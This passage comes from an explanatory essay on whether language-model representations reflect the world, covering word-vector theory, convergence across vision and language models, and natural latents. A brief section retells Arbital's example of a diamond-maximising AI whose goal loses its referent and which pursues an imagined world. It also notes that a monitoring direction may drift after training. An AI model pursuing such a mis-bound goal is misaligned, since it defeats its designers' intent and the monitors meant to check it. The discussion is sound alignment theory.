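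Word vectors also do fairly well on inner states. Valen Tagliabue and colleagues reported that a "pain direction" in 25 language models separated painful situations from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88. They were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), a distinction the language models could make.

### From counts to vectors

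Word2vec's vectors provably summarise co-occurrence counts. The program gives each word w one vector and each neighbouring word c another. Training raises the dot product x of the two vectors for pairs that appear together in the text, and lowers it for made-up pairs, in which c is a random word. There are k made-up pairs for every real one. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) worked out where these two effects balance.

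Let A be the number of times a pair occurs in the text and B the number of times we expect it among the made-up pairs. The part of the training objective that involves this pair is

A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

This is highest when A σ(−x) = B σ(x). Because σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the best dot product is x = log(A/B). If N is the total number of pairs and n counts how many contain a given word or combination, then B = k · n(w) · n(c) / N, and so

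x = log [n(w, c) · N / (n(w) · n(c))] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they appear together than they would by chance. Suppose "Canada" is in 1,000 of a million pairs and "snow" is in 2,000. By chance, they would appear together twice. If they appear together 20 times, their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3.

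Training therefore amounts to factorising a large table of PMI values, that is, finding two lists of vectors whose dot products reproduce it. The match is exact only if the vectors have enough entries for every dot product to vary independently. Real word vectors have only a few hundred entries, so the match is approximate, and training penalises errors on rare pairs less than errors on frequent ones.

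### Parallelograms

Short vectors can reproduce only the strongest patterns in such a table, which are its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying the table by it gives the same list times a constant, called the eigenvalue. We take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, scale each to length 1, and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. A word's vector is made up of that word's entries in the resulting lists.

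Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, use this to explain why king − man + woman lands near queen. They assume that words have yes-or-no attributes, and that each attribute multiplies the chance of two words appearing together by its own factor. Royal words attract other royal words, for example, and female words attract other female words. The logarithm in the PMI turns these products into sums. Let g be 1 for male words and −1 for female ones, and let r be 1 for royal words and −1 for common ones. In the simplest case, the PMI of words i and j is

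constant + a² gᵢ gⱼ + b² rᵢ rⱼ,

where a and b measure how strongly the two attributes affect co-occurrence. Apart from a constant one, the eigenvectors are just the lists of g and r values. This gives king = (a, b), man = (a, −b), woman = (−a, −b) and queen = (−a, b), so that king − man + woman = (−a, b), which is exactly queen.

Real text is noisier, but analogies computed from Wikipedia worked better with the logarithm than without it, as the theory predicts. They also still work after removing all sentences that contain both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". The theory explains this because the gender pattern depends on every word that has a gender.

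### Circles and maps

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) replace yes-or-no attributes with a position, such as the time of year. They assume that the chance of two months appearing together depends only on the time between them, after adjusting for how common each month's name is. An example with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Each season has an association of 4 with itself, 2 with each neighbour and 1 with the opposite season.

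| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has the largest eigenvalue, 9, but its entry is the same for every season. The next two eigenvectors, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both have an eigenvalue of 3. Using them as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order. The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 1.

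For the twelve months, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves over the year, and the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. Historical years don't wrap around, so their waves form an open curve with ripples. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found these patterns in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in language models. Their theory also explains why linear probes can easily read dates and coordinates, since a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, as in a Fourier series.

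### Flower, tree, bird and fish

Nava and Wyart apply the same method to taxonomies. They found that words appear together more often when fewer steps separate them in WordNet, and that the association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps. An example with two plants, flower and tree, and two animals, bird and fish, can use the same numbers as the last example, with 4 for a word and itself, 2 for two different plants or two different animals, and 1 for a plant and an animal.

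| Eigenvector (flower, tree, bird, fish) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | Nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | Plants from animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | Flower from tree |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | Bird from fish |

After scaling, the word vectors are

flower = (√2, 1, 1, 0), tree = (√2, 1, −1, 0), bird = (√2, −1, 0, 1), fish = (√2, −1, 0, −1).

Their dot products equal the original numbers. For flower and tree, the result is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and for flower and bird it is 2 − 1 = 1. Vectors with only the first two entries would separate plants from animals but not flowers from trees, so the finer divisions need more dimensions. The last two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, so any rotation of them within their plane would work equally well. In real data, the flower–tree and bird–fish divisions may therefore appear mixed together.

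The average of flower and tree, (√2, 1, 0, 0), can serve as a vector for "plant". Subtracting it from flower gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to the plant vector. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma, but here it comes from three numbers about co-occurrence.

Nava and Wyart proved that the order from broad to fine holds for larger trees in which every kind has two subkinds, and tested it on 15-word trees from WordNet. The leading eigenvectors of both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the predictions much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words. They conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model, but that it doesn't arise because it is useful.

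### Why training favours directions

These theorems are about word2vec and don't cover how transformers learn. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from next-word prediction instead. In its model, each possible next word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and the context determines some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open.

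Training on contexts that leave gender open tends to make the differences queen − king and woman − man similar. Suppose the model has learned the right odds of female over male, and these odds don't depend on the other concepts. Under the softmax, both differences must then have the same dot product with the activation in each such context. The differences must therefore agree in every direction those activations span.

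Contexts that settle the gender have a stronger effect, because the word with the wrong gender should have a probability of zero, which a softmax can approach but never reach. Let v be the difference between two words such as "queen" and "king", and let w₁ and w₀ be the activations for a female and a male context. The simplified loss is

exp(−w₁·v) + exp(w₀·v).

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can always reduce this further by making v longer. As v grows, its direction approaches the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. This direction depends on the contexts, not the words, so the differences for all male–female pairs become parallel. The loss doesn't reward parallel vectors as such. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) calls a preference of this kind, which comes from the objective and the algorithm together, an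 implicit bias.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found average cosines of at least 0.97 between difference vectors for the same concept. They also proved, under additional assumptions, that gradient descent aligns the differences between contexts with the differences between words. This could explain why the ordinary dot product often works reasonably well, even though the training objective alone doesn't determine angles. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned more closely with the difference between French and Spanish words than with most other concepts, but the alignment was weaker than in the simulations.

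The theory assumes that there is a word for every combination of concepts, and its main theorems cover only part of the training problem. It also assumes the concepts from the start, which matters more for whether the geometry reflects the world or only text. Its explanation of why a network would store gender as a direction would hold equally well if gender were only a property of words, so the linear form itself is not evidence for either view.

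### What the counts depend on

One reply to the deflationary argument is that the world shapes the statistics of text. Karkada and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They deleted every entry for a pair of months from Wikipedia's co-occurrence table and computed new 1,000-dimensional vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings). The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also depends on the season, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

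To explain this, they treat the time of year, t, as a hidden variable. Each word i is most common at its own time tᵢ:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' times. This is the symmetry that produces the circle. People write about skiing and December together because skiing happens in winter, so a summary of these counts is also partly a summary of the year. The third step of the argument is therefore too quick, since a set of vectors can summarise word counts and model part of the world at the same time.

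But this reply doesn't establish which part of the world the vectors model. British spelling, for example, reflects the history of the British Empire much more than longitude. According to the title of a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, cited in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Middle-earth doesn't exist, so recovering a map from text doesn't by itself show that the place is real.

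Another reply is that the origin of a pattern doesn't determine what a network does with it. Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic with circular representations of numbers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to determine when to break a line. Fixed word vectors have no later layers that could use them this way. Barenholtz therefore says causal and behavioural evidence is outside the scope of his comparison, and doesn't claim that language models lack world models.

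Averages of word vectors also ignore word order, so they can't explain the spatial relations that Tehenan and colleagues read from Llama 3.2. A deflationist could answer that the statistics of whole sentences would explain the relations, and that is probably true. But everything a language model learns in pretraining comes from the statistics of word sequences. If "statistics" includes all such patterns, a model could learn only statistics and still have a world model.

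Barenholtz suggests separating the two explanations by testing places or people whose described location or date differs from what their names suggest, or by leaving whole groups out of the probe's training. When he left out one continent at a time, every representation, including Llama-2's, did worse than always guessing the average. When he left out a block of years, Llama-2 had a small positive R² for dates of death (0.19), while the averaged word vectors had a negative one.

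The result for continents is evidence against a map that a single linear rule can decode everywhere, but it is weaker evidence against the existence of any map. If the network stores positions as waves, a weighted sum of those waves could easily be nearly linear over four continents and curve on the fifth.

The argument's conclusion therefore holds only for geometry considered by itself. We would expect word associations to produce a circle of months, or a latitude that can be read from a model's activations, so finding either is little evidence that the model has learned more than those associations, though it doesn't rule this out.

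### What makes a state about Paris

A network might have and use a direction that carries information about Paris. Whether that direction represents the city, or only the word "Paris" and the words that appear near it, depends on what makes any state represent something.

On a causal theory of representation, a state is about the thing that reliably causes it. Paris affects language models indirectly, since it affects what people write and their texts shape the weights. But the text is a closer cause than the city, so a defender of the theory has to explain why the model's state is about Paris rather than the text. The same problem arises for a person who has only read about Paris, although that person has seen other cities.

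Yetman distinguishes correlations due to causes, like the one between smoke and fire, from structural correspondences, like the one between a map and a city. Both can carry information. But structure alone does not determine what is represented, because a circle of twelve points corresponds equally well to the months of the year and the hours on a clock face.

Role-based theories are based on what the state does in the system. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and activated most strongly only for that bridge. Beckmann and Queloz accept that such a correlation isn't enough, because any system that learns to predict the products of a complex process will develop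 internal variables that correlate with the variables of that process. But the feature also affected behaviour, since the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge when the Anthropic researchers fixed the feature at ten times its maximum.

This is good evidence that the feature has a role, but much of that role is relating one piece of text to another, so a sceptic could say that it represents only talk about the bridge. The feature's response to pictures makes this less plausible, because pictures connect it to the bridge's appearance without words.

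Yetman's account is also largely role-based, since it requires the system to use information in a way that fits its content, as someone does when using a map to navigate but not when using it to soak up spilled milk. But that content may be a feature of the system's own input, so his conditions also can't settle whether the geometry reflects the world or only text.

Other theories of representation are based on function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping it. If a state has the function of representing a bridge, then its activation for something else is a mistake, which gives a standard of correctness. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training is also a form of selection and so can give a network's states such functions.

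It is hard to say what training selects for. Pretraining favours whatever helps to predict text. If most writers repeat a myth, a state that tracks the myth performs its function perfectly, even though the myth is false. Later training that rewards correct answers could give states a function that depends more on the world. On this theory, two networks with the same geometry could have states that are about different things because the networks were trained differently.

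### Models, understanding and meaning

Some philosophers credit networks with a kind of understanding as well as representations. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels. A network has conceptual understanding if it represents different descriptions of a thing with one feature. It understands the state of the world if it connects these features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a compact rule that connects them. They find evidence for all three in language models or smaller networks, but they also find crude shortcuts. They therefore ask which mechanism handles a particular task rather than assign a whole model to one level.

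In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, reliable predictions based on that model, and stable "bridge principles" that connect it to its target. He argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard, but in a fractured way, since their internal variables may not match the natural variables of the domain and their competence may consist of many local pieces. For language models, he separates understanding language from understanding the world through language, because each needs its own bridge principles and evidence. Most of the co-occurrence results bear on understanding language.

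Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even a true world model would fall short of understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by the fact that its neighbours didn't fall either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime. They add that someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. They don't deny that AI systems could understand such things, but they argue that tracking states and transitions isn't enough.

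One could reply that the world model should include primality among its states. Gupta and Pruthi object that this would make the idea of a world model less explanatory and harder to falsify, but the reply is reasonable when the question is about ontology. A system that represents both numbers and dominoes has a larger ontology than one that represents only dominoes. Researchers could test for the difference by changing the supposed representation of "prime" and seeing which predictions change.

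Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that evidence about internal models can't settle whether a network means anything. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in locating meaning in shared practices, where people can challenge each other's statements, ask for reasons and hold each other responsible. On his account, only the person does these things when a person talks with a language model, and the model's sentences have meaning because people take them up and judge them. A more capable model would still lack a position in the practice, which no test of behaviour can detect. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

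Beckmann and Queloz mention a less demanding view, that a concept-user only has to be open to correction by third parties. Language models plausibly meet this condition, both during training and afterwards. The disagreement is about whether a concept-user must also be able to judge and take responsibility.

Networks could still represent things even if Fenoglio is right about meaning. Yetman uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by different routes. We can explain this behavior by saying that the squirrel represents the feeder's location, even though it gives no reasons and makes no commitments. A network could have an ontology in the same sense that the squirrel has a map, even if the network's sentences get their meaning entirely from the people who read them.

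## Whether different networks and people divide the world alike

Networks that learn about the same world from different data should represent similar kinds and relations if the world determines which ones they represent, but there is no reason to expect this if accidents of training do. Some vision models learn only from pictures, which makes them a useful comparison for language models.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and texts correspond to the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, better models recover more of the reality that produces them.

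### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks' activations can't be compared entry by entry, because the entries mean different things and the networks may have different numbers of them. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network places close together.

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model.
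3. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the most similar activations. Do the same for its caption among the other captions.
4. Count how many of the ten items are the same in both lists, divide by ten, and average over all the pictures.

Suppose we look for only two neighbours, and one picture shows a husky in the snow. The vision model's nearest pictures show a wolf and a snowplough, and the language model's nearest captions describe a wolf and a poodle. One of the two neighbours matches, so the husky picture scores 0.5.

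Huh and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16. This is far above the roughly 0.01 (10/1,023) expected from unrelated models, though it still means that more than eight in ten neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more test tasks were also more similar to each other.

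They suggest three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world of separate events, where each event has exactly one picture and one caption. Their learner, much like word2vec in Levy and Goldberg's analysis, ends up with vectors whose dot products equal the observations' PMI, apart from a constant. Replacing each event with its picture or its caption doesn't change how often two events occur together, so

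PMI(picture a, picture b) = PMI(event a, event b) = PMI(caption a, caption b),

and both learners arrive at the same dot products. The one-to-one pairing does most of the work in this proof. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and, as Huh and colleagues concede, it's hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### The correction from EPFL

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence came from the measures. Maria Brbić says in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where she works, that the team began by asking why two independent, untrained networks should show any similarity on a measure.

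Unrelated networks can score as similar partly because their vectors have many entries. A common measure called CKA compares the table of similarities between all pairs of items in one network with the same table from the other. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so every item resembles only itself in both tables, and the tables look alike. For random vectors with d entries and n items, CKA is about d/(d + n). With 4,096 entries and 1,024 items, that gives 0.8 for two networks with nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, so deeper networks, which have more pairs, have more chances of a high score by luck.

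To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and found the best score each time. They then set a threshold τ that shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. A real score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. The table shows how closely the scores followed the language models' capability, across 204 pairs of vision and language models.

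| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All similarities between items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The whole arrangement, after rotating one onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in global structure became much weaker, but the local one did not change. Even locally, the models matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart those items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

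Their correction may be too harsh on global structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that it subtracts the highest score that shuffled captions reach at any pair of layers. Suppose the best real match is 0.5, at a layer where shuffled captions score 0.1, but shuffled captions score 0.4 at another layer. The correction then uses 0.4, which reduces the match to 0.17 instead of 0.44. For one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

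Another argument that networks share global structure is less convincing. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of connections and compared which items were linked. Agreement on these links increased with capability even after the correction, though agreement on distances was much weaker. But such a set always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the result mostly repeats the one for neighbours.

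### Cars in the same pose

With only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very near. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both networks group cars together, but in a large collection a vision model may match a photo of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same model of car. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items, the score stayed stable.

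Shi and colleagues note that part of the drop comes from a stricter test, because ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region. But pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test, so vision and language models do seem to disagree about fine detail.

Its size is less clear. Koepke and colleagues also gave language models long descriptions of photos from 1,000 labelled classes and compared how the networks ranked the distances between photos. Within a class, vision and language models agreed 77 to 85% as well as vision models agreed with each other. For distances between class averages, their agreement was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, the networks agreed about the details within a class nearly as well as about how the classes are arranged.

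Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer match vision models better as they improve on reasoning tests. The captions may be partly responsible. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models. The correlation between their general knowledge and their match with vision models was 0.46 with Wikipedia's noisy captions, 0.66 with careful human descriptions, and 0.59 with those descriptions shortened to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with the match, which makes sense if the networks mainly share knowledge of visible things. The best matches between vision and language scored just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

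Shared neighbourhoods are decent evidence that networks sort things into similar broad kinds. They are weaker evidence of a shared ontology, because a network can place huskies near wolves without using that grouping for anything. Two networks can also place the same things near each other but encode them with different features, just as sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares directions that the Jacobian lens selects for their effect on a model's output, and reports that those from language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. A rotation preserves every angle and distance, so a close fit would be stronger evidence than shared neighbours.

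### An AI that makes diamonds

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, discusses the worry among alignment researchers that an AI's concepts may not match ours. Its example is an AI told to make as much diamond as possible. The goal looks precise because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the AI's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The AI's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to four other type-6 objects. Then experiments reveal that atoms have parts. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with its electrons, and would keep counting diamonds. But a model built from protons and electrons has no type-6 objects, so the AI's goal no longer refers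 to anything in it.

If the AI can consider only worlds made of basic atoms, the simplest one that fits the evidence may contain a giant computer that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation. Arbital calls the task of attaching the old goal to the new model "utility rebinding", and gives no formula for it. The old concept may not settle every case. For example, it doesn't determine whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon.

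This could happen long before an AI discovers new physics, because a system might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. By the same reasoning, a direction that researchers use to monitor a network may represent something else after further training.

One commenter on the article objects that the problem in the example arises because someone wrote the definition of diamond into the AI by hand. A system that learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could use the same method to find diamonds in its new model. The objection is a good one for neural networks, since nobody writes their concepts into them, but it assumes that the new model still has something corresponding to diamond.

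### Variables that must translate

When can we be sure of that? Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give an answer for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once we know Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
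2. Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose a box contains two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. We draw a coin and toss it in two batches of 1,000. The first batch helps us predict the second, but only because it shows which kind of coin we drew. The batches are independent once we know the kind (mediation), and either batch alone is enough to make us almost certain of the kind (redundancy).

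Bob may never have thought about sorts of coin. He might note only whether most tosses were heads, or keep the full list of results from the first batch. But his variable has to make the batches independent, so it must contain everything they have in common, including the sort of coin. We can therefore always work out Alice's variable from Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his variable, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. For Alice's variable to be recoverable from either choice, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

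The theorem also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. When the bias is close to one half, one batch may have mostly heads and the other mostly tails. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

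The winning side is not a natural latent in this version, because it fails mediation. If 700 of the first 1,000 tosses were heads, about 700 is a good guess for the next batch, but we couldn't make that guess from "mostly heads" alone. The bias comes closer, since the batches are independent once we know it, and we can estimate it from each batch to within about 0.03.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader claim that many different systems will converge on such variables when they learn to predict the world, and that many everyday human concepts are among them. Temperature is plausibly one of these variables, because it can be estimated from any sizeable region of a gas in equilibrium, and distant regions are nearly independent given the temperature. A weaker version is that the world has a limited set of useful concepts, and each mind learns the ones its data and purposes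 call for. People who have never seen snow won't have a concept of it, but they would soon form one in a snowy place.

The theorem alone establishes little about trained networks, because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions, divide the world into the same parts, and have variables that account for all the dependence between those parts. It doesn't show that a natural latent exists for diamonds or dogs, and a network that predicts well using many local rules may have no such variable.

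Translation can also be trivial. If Bob keeps the whole first batch, Alice's variable can be recovered from his only in the way that a book's subject can be recovered from its text. In terms of the five premises, the guarantee covers presence but not use, and the translation could be any function, however complicated. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they don't prove, is that systems with limited capacity will represent natural latents separately, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts independent.

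### Colours, textures and snow

Some similarities that people see do appear in networks. Earlier research had found that distances between colours in language models resemble the differences people see, and Huh and colleagues reproduced this with 20 colour words. They then arranged colours without using language, by counting how often they occur within four pixels of each other in small photos, and got roughly the same layout. This is fairly good evidence that the layout doesn't depend on how people talk. But it still depends partly on human vision, because cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes.

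Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could refer to. That suggests people share many concepts before they share a language. But people also have similar brains, so this doesn't show that a very different system would form the same concepts.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. His conditions for saying that a network has a concept are close to presence and use. He cites transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task works well on another after a little more training, as evidence that networks learn human concepts. As evidence against this, he cites adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person would hardly notice but that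 alter the network's answer.

Image classifiers also use textures that predict the right label but that people ignore. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, a shortcut that fails when the background changes. But some of the textures might be real patterns that science has not yet described, and using those would not be a mistake even though they don't match human concepts. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so a texture would become a human concept once a researcher could explain it.

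### A common source

Networks might agree with each other and with people simply because they learned our way of dividing up the world from us. Language models learn from sentences that people wrote, and vision models learn mostly from photos that people chose to take. Networks trained this way would agree even if our way were only one of many that work equally well. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect the match in broad categories because of overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, since researchers often try to build systems that perform like people.

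The choice of training data matters. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on the text accompanying 940 million web images. It matched vision models better (0.184) than a general language model with 72 billion parameters did (0.154). This result fits the objection, because the small model learned from what people write alongside pictures, but it also fits the Platonic hypothesis, because such text contains more information about visible things.

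Human data doesn't guarantee human concepts, however, since the image classifiers learned from human labels and still relied on textures. The objection also doesn't explain why people have the concepts they do, which the world may have shaped too. The Othello network relied less on human data, because it learned to represent the board from random games that no person had played or described. But its tokens already named the squares, so people had supplied the individuals and the network had to learn only their states.

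A better test would use data that people neither selected nor described. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as a bat's world of echoes. Researchers could train a network on echoes recorded at random places and compare its neighbourhoods with those of a language model. If it grouped trees with trees and walls with walls, human descriptions couldn't explain the grouping. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because echoes carry no information about colour or writing.
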